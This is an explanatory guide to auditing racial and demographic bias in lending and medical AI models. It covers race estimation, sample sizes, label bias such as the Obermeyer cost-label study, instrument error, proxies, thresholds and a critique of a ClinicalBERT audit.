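Among the Black and White voters in North Carolina, a was 77% and b was 11%, so a true gap of 20 percentage points in loan approvals would appear to be about 13 points. An auditor might then conclude that a lender's approval rates for the two groups were much closer than they were.

But mislabelled people often don't fare like the rest of their group. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it was $3.42. The method is more likely to label people as Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and premiums differed between areas in ways related to the labelling errors. The problem looks unusually bad in this data set because the premiums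 are area averages for a standard driver. In real lending data, where income and credit history also count, labelling errors related to location may matter less.

Greenwald and colleagues found a distortion in the other direction in applications to an online marketplace for small-business loans. They estimated applicants' race from LinkedIn photographs, and these estimates matched self-reported race far better than BISG's did. The approval gap between Black and non-Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points using photographs and 1.3 using BISG, so BISG understated the gap by 43%. Random mixing of the groups may not be the only cause, because lenders who know that regulators use BISG have a reason to approve people it labels Black, whatever their actual race. BISG's errors also varied with social class, as it was more likely to miss Black borrowers with postgraduate degrees.

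Chernenko and Scharfstein expected that using estimated race would understate the direct effect of race, but noted that it could exaggerate other findings. If the estimates are more accurate in places with more racial prejudice, the gap there will look bigger partly because the researcher has measured it better. They therefore used voter records for their main result, that Black-owned restaurants were 25 percentage points less likely than White-owned ones to receive a loan from the programme.

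Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez made the broadest comparison, testing seven methods on 267,212 of the programme's loans with self-reported race. They compared how often each group borrowed from financial technology companies rather than from other lenders. BIFSG was the best method overall at classifying individuals but the worst at estimating the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers, which it overstated by more than 40%. NamePrism, a machine-learning tool that uses only names, understated that gap by about 30%. BISG and BIFSG also got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong.

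Random errors therefore most likely understate the gap, but an auditor can't assume this and scale the gap up by a fixed amount. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced a method called BIRDiE, which tries to correct the error by comparing surnames. Suppose that, in one area, lenders approve 64% of applicants with a surname whose holders are 80% Black, and 76% of applicants with a surname whose holders are 20% Black. A 60-point difference in racial make-up goes with a 12-point difference in approvals, which implies a true gap of 20 points. This works only if surnames don't predict approval among people of the same race in the same area. In the test by Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, BIRDiE came closest to the true gap between Black and White borrowers. It did less well for Asian borrowers, probably because their surnames also indicate which country their families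 came from, and incomes differ greatly between those communities.

*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* instead feeds BISG estimates and other demographic data into a second model to weaken the link between errors and social class. Auditors should check whichever method they choose against self-reported race for some of the same population, such as a lender's mortgage customers, and report how much the gap changes between methods. If the gap changes direction, the audit hasn't established which group is worse off.

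### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose that the labels are correct and a model detects an infection in 20 of 25 infected patients from one group. Its measured true positive rate is 80%, but another 25 patients would probably give a different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.8, the margin is about 16 percentage points for 25 patients and 4 points for 400, so it takes sixteen times as many patients to cut the margin to a quarter. The formula is rough for groups as small as 25, where the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%.

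Here n is the number of patients who have the infection, because the true positive rate is calculated only from them. If 10% of patients are infected, the auditor needs records for 4,000 members of the group to get 400 cases. The false positive rate is calculated from the other 3,600, so the same audit can estimate it precisely and still have too few cases to estimate the rate of missed infections well.

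Comparing two groups adds their uncertainties together. A useful figure to calculate in advance is the smallest detectable gap, meaning the true gap that a standard 5% significance test would find 80% of the time. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ cases, it is approximately:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂))

With 400 cases in each group and a true positive rate of about 80%, the smallest difference in that rate that an audit can reliably detect between the groups is 8 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 cases in each group. With 25 cases in one group and 400 in the other, the smallest detectable difference is 23 points, and adding more cases to the larger group barely reduces it.

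A test this weak could find no significant difference even if the model missed twice as many infections in the smaller group, so that result is not evidence of fairness. To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out gaps above a chosen size.

Using estimated race makes the shortage worse. If random labelling errors shrink a gap to 66% of its true size, as in the North Carolina example, an audit needs more than twice as many people to detect it.

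### Combined groups and false alarms

Checking race and sex separately can miss serious gaps between groups defined by both. For example, a model might detect 70% of infections in Black women and White men, and 90% in Black men and White women. If the four groups have equal numbers of infected people, the detection rate is 80% for each race and each sex, so neither comparison shows a gap. Real gaps seldom cancel out this exactly, but Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe an AI tool for screening chest X-rays that had high error rates for Black and Hispanic women.

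Each added attribute leaves fewer cases to test. The table shows a hospital with 10,000 patients, where 10% of each group has the infection. Half of the patients are women, 12% are Black and 10% are over 75. The model finds about 80% of cases. The last column compares each group with all other patients.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Margin of error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
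| Women | 5,000 | 500 | 4 points | 7 points |
| Black patients | 1,200 | 120 | 7 points | 11 points |
| Black women | 600 | 60 | 10 points | 15 points |
| Black women over 75 | 60 | 6 | 32 points | 46 points |

The formulas are too crude for six cases, but no formula would make that row informative.

More groups also mean more tests. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the model treats them all equally and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, on average two will seem to show bias by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Testing three fairness measures for every group raises the expected number of false alarms to six. An auditor who reports only the most striking result will probably be reporting a chance difference.

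### What to do about small groups

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the p-value threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it increases the smallest detectable gap by about 45%. That increase is most harmful for the smallest groups, where only large gaps were detectable even before the correction.

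The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 ÷ 40, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ 40, and so on, then flags every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02. Bonferroni flags only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. In a bias audit, where missing a real problem can harm patients, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better way to decide which groups to examine again with new data. The auditor can exempt a few comparisons from the correction by naming them in advance, for instance because earlier research found that similar models failed the same group.

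Corrections reduce false alarms but add no information about small groups. Pooling data does add information, but it requires assuming that the people combined are alike. An auditor might merge several years of records, which is reasonable if neither the model nor the patients have changed much. Merging different communities is riskier. If a model finds 60% of cases in one community and 90% in another of the same size, the pooled figure is 75%, which hides the first community's lower rate. The differences among Asian borrowers that caused problems for BIRDiE are a reason to be cautious about treating a broad category as one group.

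Partial pooling uses a statistical model to move each group's result towards the overall average, and it moves the results of small groups furthest. A group with 25 cases and a measured rate of 60% might get an estimate of 75% if the average is 80%. This removes a lot of noise, but it also shrinks real gaps in the groups with the least evidence, so the auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

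Data from several sites are better if the auditor can get them. Sixteen hospitals with 25 cases each provide 400 cases, which cuts the margin of error from 16 percentage points to about 4 if the model performs similarly everywhere. The hospitals only need to share counts of detected and missed cases by group, not patient records. But if Black patients mostly attend hospitals where the model works badly for everyone, the combined data will show a racial gap even if no single hospital has one. The auditor should therefore compare groups within each hospital before combining the results, and also report the overall gap, because patients experience it whatever its cause.

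Sometimes none of this is possible, and the auditor has data on only 60 infected Black women and can't find more. The report should then give the number of cases, the interval around the result and the smallest detectable gap, which the auditor should calculate before looking at the results. If the report says only "We found no significant difference", the hospital can't tell whether the model is fair or the test had too few cases to detect a gap. If it says "With 60 cases, we had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 points and would probably have missed one smaller than 10", the hospital can decide whether that is good enough for the patients involved.

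## Checking the source data for bias

Once the auditor knows which group each person belongs to, the next step is to check the records the model learned from. Those records may include too few people from a group, or contain readings from an instrument that works poorly on that group. A label may reflect the care people received rather than how ill they were, and some people's records may be nearly empty. Each fault needs its own check, and an auditor who only measures how well the model fits its data will miss several of them.

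### Groups that are scarce in the data

A model trained on data from few members of a group tends to give them predictions that suit everyone else. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes a model that predicted hospital deaths from intensive-care records. Racial imbalance among the patients affected its performance, and its true positive rate fell as low as 25%. Having too few people from a group also distorts reference data. Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a genomic database with so few people of African ancestry that harmless gene variants were misclassified as causes of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. A variant that is common in people of African ancestry looks rare in such a database, and geneticists treat rarity as one sign that a variant may be harmful.

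The simplest check compares each group's share of the data with its share of the people the system will serve. If a group makes up 20% of a hospital's patients but 5% of the training records, the developer can give each of the group's records a weight of 20 ÷ 5, or 4, during training. This makes errors on the group count for more, but it doesn't add any new information about the group.

Weighting has had mixed results. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, combined weighting with indicators of missing data in a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The gap in flag rates between racial groups fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, but their error rates became less equal. When they applied the same method to Medicare claims, the gap in flag rates grew from 69.3 to 73.0 points.

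A group can also have its correct share of the data and still have too few records for the model to learn from. If a community makes up 3% of patients and 3% of the records, those records may include only a handful of people with the disease. The auditor can check for this with a learning curve, by training the model on 250 of the group's records, then 500, then 1,000, and plotting its error on other members of the group each time. If the error is still falling at 1,000, more records would probably help. If it levelled off at 500, something other than the number of records is causing the error.

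### Instruments that measure some groups worse

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that the National Health Service (NHS) in England supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared the readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

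On average, pulse oximeter readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, but the difference in missed cases was much larger. NHS guidance told home users to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for patients with dark skin.

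A small average error can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose that readings for patients with a true level of 92% follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the curve is centred on 93%, about 16% of readings are above 94.5% and appear on the screen as 95% or more, compared with about 37% if it is centred on 94%. The average error alone would have made these oximeters look nearly fair, so an auditor should compare an instrument with a more reliable one separately for each group, and count the errors at the threshold where someone acts on the reading.

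A model that takes oximeter readings receives the same error. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, warns that the error can carry through into models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The readings also carry information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers trained models to guess patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. The models reached an AUROC of 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial readings, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor can use such a comparison to look for suspect instruments, though it doesn't show which group's readings are wrong.

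A measurement error doesn't always change what happens to patients. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used causal analysis to isolate how much racial differences in oximeter error affected the use of invasive ventilation in intensive care. They found a minimal effect, contrary to earlier work. This doesn't contradict the results on missed cases, because doctors in intensive care have blood tests and can see the patient, while someone at home may have only the oximeter reading. The error could also matter more for a model that relies heavily on that reading.

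### Labels that record past decisions

Many labels record what somebody decided. A diagnosis appears in the records only if a clinician looked for the disease, so an untested patient usually counts as healthy. A lending model trained on past approvals instead of repayment reproduces the loan officers' decisions, including any prejudice in them. Even an expert's reading of a scan is a judgement, which may be more accurate for some patients than for others.

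*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo et al., 2026) gives an example involving knee X-rays. Radiologists grade the severity of knee damage on a standard scale, and Black patients often report more pain than their grade would suggest. Researchers trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays. Its severity score accounted for much more of the racial disparity in pain than the radiologists' grades did, so the X-rays contained relevant information that the standard label left out.

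An auditor checking a label first traces how it came about. Adebamowo and colleagues suggest asking who had access to testing and referral, where clinicians confirmed the diagnosis, and which groups' records were more likely to contain coding errors. They also suggest asking whether a stand-in measure could reflect cost or access to care instead of the condition it stands for. The auditor then needs a second measure of the same thing from a different source. If people from two groups have the same label value but one group is consistently worse off on the second measure, the label understates that group's need.

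### The Obermeyer study

The best-known use of this check is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and primary care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as data on the patients' later health.

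The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of conditions depends on diagnoses. If doctors had overlooked illness more often in Black patients, the count would have understated the gap.

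The cause was the label, the next year's medical costs. Sicker patients cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination by doctors, lower trust in doctors, and barriers such as transport and time off work. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference.

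Suppose, for example, that each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year in one group and $700 in another, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $5,000 a year. A patient in the first group qualifies with five conditions, but a patient in the second needs eight, because seven cost only $4,900.

An auditor who compared this model's predictions with actual costs would find no errors in either group. For example, it predicts $4,900 for the patient with seven conditions, and that patient costs $4,900. The real algorithm was not perfect, but its scores were roughly calibrated to cost for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Improving the cost predictions would therefore not have removed the difference in health.

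### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated how many Black patients an algorithm without this bias would select. In a simulation, they replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a forecast of what retraining would achieve.

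They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
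| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The patients selected had more illness but accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose, so an auditor needs to ask about it before judging the label.

Doctors' involvement barely raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled. The share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

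After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost, while keeping the same features and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Thin credit files and incomplete records

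A lender's data can include many people from a group but little information about each of them. Someone with one credit card and two years of history has a thin credit file, which gives a scoring model less data than a 20-year record of mortgages and car loans.

Suppose half of a group's applicants have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk, and the lender approves anyone below 10%. With full credit files, the lender can distinguish the two halves and approves the safer one. With empty files, everyone gets the group's average risk of 12%, and the lender approves nobody. The scores are still calibrated, because 12% of the group is expected to default, so the auditor should also compare how well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers in each group.

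Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports for 50 million US consumers to test whether a gap in credit-score accuracy came from the model or the data. A widely used score had an AUROC 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. The researchers trained separate models for each group and also gave disadvantaged groups more weight. Neither change closed much of the gap, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. Differences in the credit files, including number of loans, length of history, past defaults and number of account types, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no past defaults, perhaps because lenders report defaults differently or because some groups' defaults are harder to predict.

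In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups cut the gap in their approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who were already creditworthy. A thin credit file can also stay thin, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

Medical records have a similar weakness. Cross and colleagues note that poorer patients have fewer diagnostic tests and are more likely to use several hospitals with separate record systems. A patient with no heart failure code in one hospital's records may have a healthy heart or may have been treated elsewhere. A model that can't distinguish between these cases will underestimate the risk for patients treated elsewhere. Developers often delete incomplete records, but this removes a larger share of poorer patients than of others.

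An auditor can check for both problems by counting how many fields are empty in each group's records, how many years each record covers and how many tests or accounts it contains. The auditor can then compare the model's performance between groups, using only people with equally full records, to see how much of a gap comes from the records. If the gap remains, the auditor should look at the labels and the model.

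### Repayment that nobody observed

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose a lender approved 100 of 1,000 applicants from one neighbourhood, and five of them defaulted. The default rate for all 1,000 would have been 5.9% if the other 900 had defaulted at a rate of 6%, and 27.5% if they had defaulted at a rate of 30%. The lender's data are equally consistent with both. A model trained on the 100 approved borrowers has to extrapolate to everyone else, and its predictions are least reliable for the groups that the lender used to reject most often.

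The auditor should start by comparing rejection rates, because a high rate in one group means more of its outcomes are missing. Blattner and Nelson used two methods to fill in the missing outcomes. In one of them, they looked up rejected mortgage applicants in credit bureau data to see whether they had defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, so it was a reasonable substitute. However, this method doesn't work for applicants with no other loans, who often have the least credit history.

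The second method relied on changes in how strict banks were. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more just before an examination, so some applicants get mortgages that the same bank would have refused them a year earlier. How these borrowers repay shows how risky applicants near the cutoff are, but it is much less informative about those far below it, whom the bank would reject at any time.

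### Associations that language models absorb from text

A language model can pick up bias from the wording of its training text, even without a labelled outcome. If clinical notes about one group more often describe patients as "non-compliant", the model learns to give that word a higher probability in notes about that group, whether the patients ignored advice or couldn't afford their medicine. This association can then affect the model's wording or recommendation when it summarises a new patient's record.

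Kulkarni and Visweswaran attribute racial inequities in language models partly to training text that misrepresents the population's diversity, and warn that the models can amplify stereotypes. The problem predates chatbots; Obermeyer and colleagues cite 2017 research that found language-processing algorithms encoded language in gendered ways.

A hospital that trains a model on its own notes can search them for words that express doubt or blame. It can then compare how often these words appear in notes about patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and a similar severity of illness. Deleting the race field from the records wouldn't remove these words. Outside auditors usually can't search a commercial model's training text, and later stages of training may have changed how the model responds, so they have to check whether its answers associate doubt or blame with particular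 groups of patients.

### How AEquity tests labels and group sizes

The checks so far require either a trusted second measure or a model that someone has already trained. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to find distorted labels and scarce groups earlier, using a small sample. It uses the learning curve of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. The more varied a set of patients is, the more examples the network needs before it reconstructs new records well.

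The method works as follows:

1. Draw a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For the hospital data from the Obermeyer study, the sample was 1,024 patients, or 3% of those available.
2. Pick a candidate label, such as high cost, and select the patients in one group who have it.
3. Train the autoencoder on increasing numbers of these patients and record its reconstruction error each time.
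4. Fit a curve to the errors and use its second derivative, which measures how fast the curve is levelling off, to estimate how many records the network needs. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so an increase of 1 means twice as many records.
5. Repeat this for the other group and for the other candidate labels. If the two groups' values differ a lot, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each. Prefer the label with the smallest difference.
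6. Combine the groups and calculate the value again. If it is no higher than the separate values, the main problem is too few records, and collecting equal numbers from both groups should help. If combining them raises the value, the groups differ in ways that equal numbers won't fix, and the developer should collect more from the group with the higher value.

The method identified the same problem in the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. With total cost as the label, the values for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. Among lower-risk patients, some difference remained with every label. Ordinary accuracy couldn't have distinguished between the labels, because models predicted all three about equally well.

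Gulamali and colleagues also used AEquity to decide which chest X-rays to add to a training set. Across nine findings, the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. But the gap can also shrink when the model gets worse for both groups, as it did for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The AUROC for that finding fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients.

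The benefits were smaller with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate type of image model. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended the existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. For pneumonia, the AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784. For pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung, the AUROC fell slightly for both groups and a large gap between them remained.

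A third test used a US health survey to predict deaths. AEquity rated death within five years a better label than death within one year, because the difference between Black and White participants was smaller (0.60 compared with 1.00). Using this label and prioritising data from Black participants reduced the gap in AUROC by up to 80%. But a clinic that needs to predict one-year risk can't simply use five-year risk instead, or vice versa. The evidence that the groups needed unequal numbers of participants is also unclear, because the paper describes the value for the combined sample as higher than either group's but reports 7.00 for both the combined sample and White participants.

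AEquity can select only from the labels it is given. The hospital data already included a count of chronic conditions, but if every available label is distorted, the developer needs new ones, which take expert time and money. A small difference between groups doesn't prove that a label measures need, and a large one may reflect real differences in illness. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference unless the data contain it, and that they have tested it mainly on classification tasks. AEquity is best used as an inexpensive way to decide which labels and groups to investigate first.

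### When more data helps

Adding records helps when a group has few of them, its labels are sound and the model's error on that group is still falling as data is added. The right mix of groups depends on the gap. In the chest X-rays, AEquity's results supported using equal numbers of men and women to address gaps between them, and adding data from one group to address several racial gaps.

Adding more people with thin credit files to the data would not help much, because each file contains too little information. A lender would need additional facts, such as whether applicants pay their rent on time. Similarly, a million more readings from a faulty oximeter would repeat the same error. The hospital needs a better instrument, or enough paired blood samples to estimate the error and correct for it.

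If the label is distorted, extra records only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing. In the example with chronic conditions, a larger data set would estimate the $700 cost more precisely and still exclude the patient with seven conditions. Extra details about each patient can also do harm. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data to predict cost. The model that used only current health found more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than the one that also used past spending and demographics.

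A better label can be too expensive to collect for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a subset of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare models. A hospital could, for example, give a random sample of patients a full health assessment, including some with low risk scores. It could then check whether patients with the same score are equally ill in each group, and whether a model trained on a different label predicts illness better.

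## Checking the design of the model for bias

Two teams of developers can start with the same records and build models that treat groups very differently. The reasons include the choice of label, what the training procedure optimises, which features the model uses, where the organisation sets the threshold and how complex the model is. An auditor with access to the model and its training data can change each of these and measure the effect on the gap between groups.

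### Training for average accuracy

Suppose a symptom is equally common in two groups, but means a 30% risk of disease in the group that makes up 90% of the data and a 10% risk in the other. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to give everyone with the symptom the same score, and the score that fits best on average is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%, or 28%. That is 2 points too low for the larger group and 18 points too high for the smaller one. If a clinic orders a biopsy when the predicted risk is above 20%, everyone in the smaller group with the symptom will have one, although their real risk is 10%.

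More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because 28% is already the single score with the lowest average squared error. Giving the two groups equal weight in training moves the score to 20%, which is wrong by 10 percentage points for both. The average squared error then rises from 36 to 100, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would reject the change. To get both groups right, the model needs information that separates them, such as a laboratory result that explains why their risks differ.

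To check whether training one model on all groups causes errors for a smaller group, the auditor can train a separate model on that group. If the separate model predicts much better than the pooled one for new members of the group, pooling caused the error. Blattner and Nelson tried separate models for credit scores and closed little of the accuracy gap between groups, so pooling wasn't the main problem there.

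### Proxies among the features

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last report from a law firm's audit of an online lender, describes a close proxy as a feature whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected attribute. US law generally treats using a close proxy as disparate treatment. An auditor can therefore check whether each feature predicts group membership and whether it still predicts repayment among people in the same group.

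Some of Upstart's features predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older. Credit data often predict age because many of them measure lengths of time. The auditors found no evidence that the features predicted repayment mainly because they predicted age. Upstart still caps the values of some of these features, which can give a model the same value for, say, a 25-year credit history and a 50-year one.

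Testing one feature at a time misses combinations of features that together reveal someone's group. For example, half of each group might rent and half might live in a city, but the renters might all live in the city in one group and in the countryside in the other. An auditor could then identify a person's group with certainty from both facts together, but not from either one alone. Machine-learning models combine features automatically, and Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method couldn't detect proxies that arise this way. An auditor can detect some of them by training a second model to predict people's group from all the features at once.

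Developers can adjust a suspect feature instead of deleting it. Upstart used to group applicants' colleges by average admission test scores. It switched to graduates' average income, then adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that their average matches that of the other colleges. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than is typical for such colleges, Upstart now treats the college as 10% above the overall average.

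### One threshold for everyone

Most lenders apply one threshold to all applicants, and moving it changes the gap in approval rates between groups even if the model stays the same. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, but Group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the threshold is low enough to approve 95% of Group A, 87% of Group B is approved, an adverse impact ratio of 0.92. If it is raised so that only 20% of Group A is approved, the figure for Group B is 9% and the ratio falls to 0.45. The auditor should calculate the gap at every threshold the organisation might plausibly use, because a lender that passes the four-fifths rule could fail it after tightening credit in a bad year.

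A single threshold also turns errors in the scores into wrong decisions, as with the biopsies. US lenders can't compensate by setting a different threshold for each group, so they have to correct the scores.

### More complex models

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several kinds of model, none of which used sensitive attributes, on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The simplest, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and social class. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.792, but had a lower ratio of 0.58. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) found a similar pattern in two public data sets, where the most accurate of three types of model also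 had the largest gap.

This may be because a flexible model finds more of the combinations that act as proxies. But complexity doesn't have to widen the gap. When Alcarva trained a model with adversarial debiasing, which penalises the model for disparities, the ratio rose to 0.84 and the AUROC was 0.765. The debiased model was less accurate than the ordinary neural network, but it had a better ratio and AUROC than the logistic regression.

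### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model can score well by recognising images from that machine, but it will then underestimate the risk of a sick patient who walked to the X-ray room. If sick patients in one group walk in more often, the model will miss more disease in that group.

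A model can use group membership as a shortcut. Alberola and colleagues, describing research by Jones and colleagues, explain that when an image reveals which group a patient belongs to, a model may learn different rules for different groups, even without group labels. If doctors underdiagnosed one group in the training data, the model can then repeat their mistake.

The auditor can check for a shortcut by comparing error rates among patients who share it, here bed patients and walk-in patients separately, or by covering the part of the image that reveals it. Removing a shortcut is harder. MEDFAIR, a benchmark that Alberola and colleagues cite, found that the leading methods for reducing bias in medical imaging don't consistently do better than ordinary training. Another team, however, reduced group differences on heart scans by changing how it sampled patients and by training models for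 each group. A hospital can't know in advance which result it will get, so the auditor has to test the corrected model as thoroughly as the original.

### Does a language model add bias of its own?

Language models learn associations from text, and training could in principle also strengthen them. Soetan (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT is an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. Its developers further trained a general model, BERT, on notes from a Boston hospital.

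Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes and inserted patient descriptions covering four racial groups and two sexes. For each version, Soetan recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed", and compared it with the probability in the same sentence about a white man. Soetan then counted how often each word appeared in real notes about each racial group. If the difference in the model's probabilities and the difference in the notes ran in opposite directions, Soetan classed the bias as generated by the model rather than inherited from the data.

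By this measure, 21 of 32 significant differences came from the model, including 12 of 15 for Black patients. For example, "requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.5 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, for several reasons:

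- The definition doesn't match the usual meaning of amplification. If the notes used a word slightly more often for one group and the model did so far more strongly, Soetan's method would class the bias as inherited.
- The notes weren't the model's only source. BERT had already learned from general text, so an association that contradicts the notes could come from there.
- The word counts look tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is what one mention in 2,100 words would give. On that basis, "declined" appeared once.
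- The paper lists only 17 of the 32 differences. It reports that all 17 survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but two have p-values of 0.050, so the correction can't have covered the tests that found nothing. With all the combinations of words and groups included, probably around 100, only the strongest three or four would have survived. These all concern "requested" and "agreed" for Black patients.

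Soetan also acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be worded unusually for clinical notes and that the audit covers one model from one hospital. The audit didn't test whether the word probabilities affect anyone's care. The method is still useful for a hospital that has both a model and its training text, if the auditor compares the size of the differences as well as their direction.

### Retraining with other choices

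To find out how much a design choice affects the gap, the auditor changes it, retrains the model on the same data and measures the gap again on people whose records neither version was trained on. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so the gap varies a little even if nothing else changes. The auditor should first retrain the original design perhaps 20 times. If its gap ranges from 6 to 8 percentage points, a gap of 6 points in a single redesigned model may be due to chance. If 20 redesigned models have gaps of 3 to 5 points, the design choice does affect the gap.

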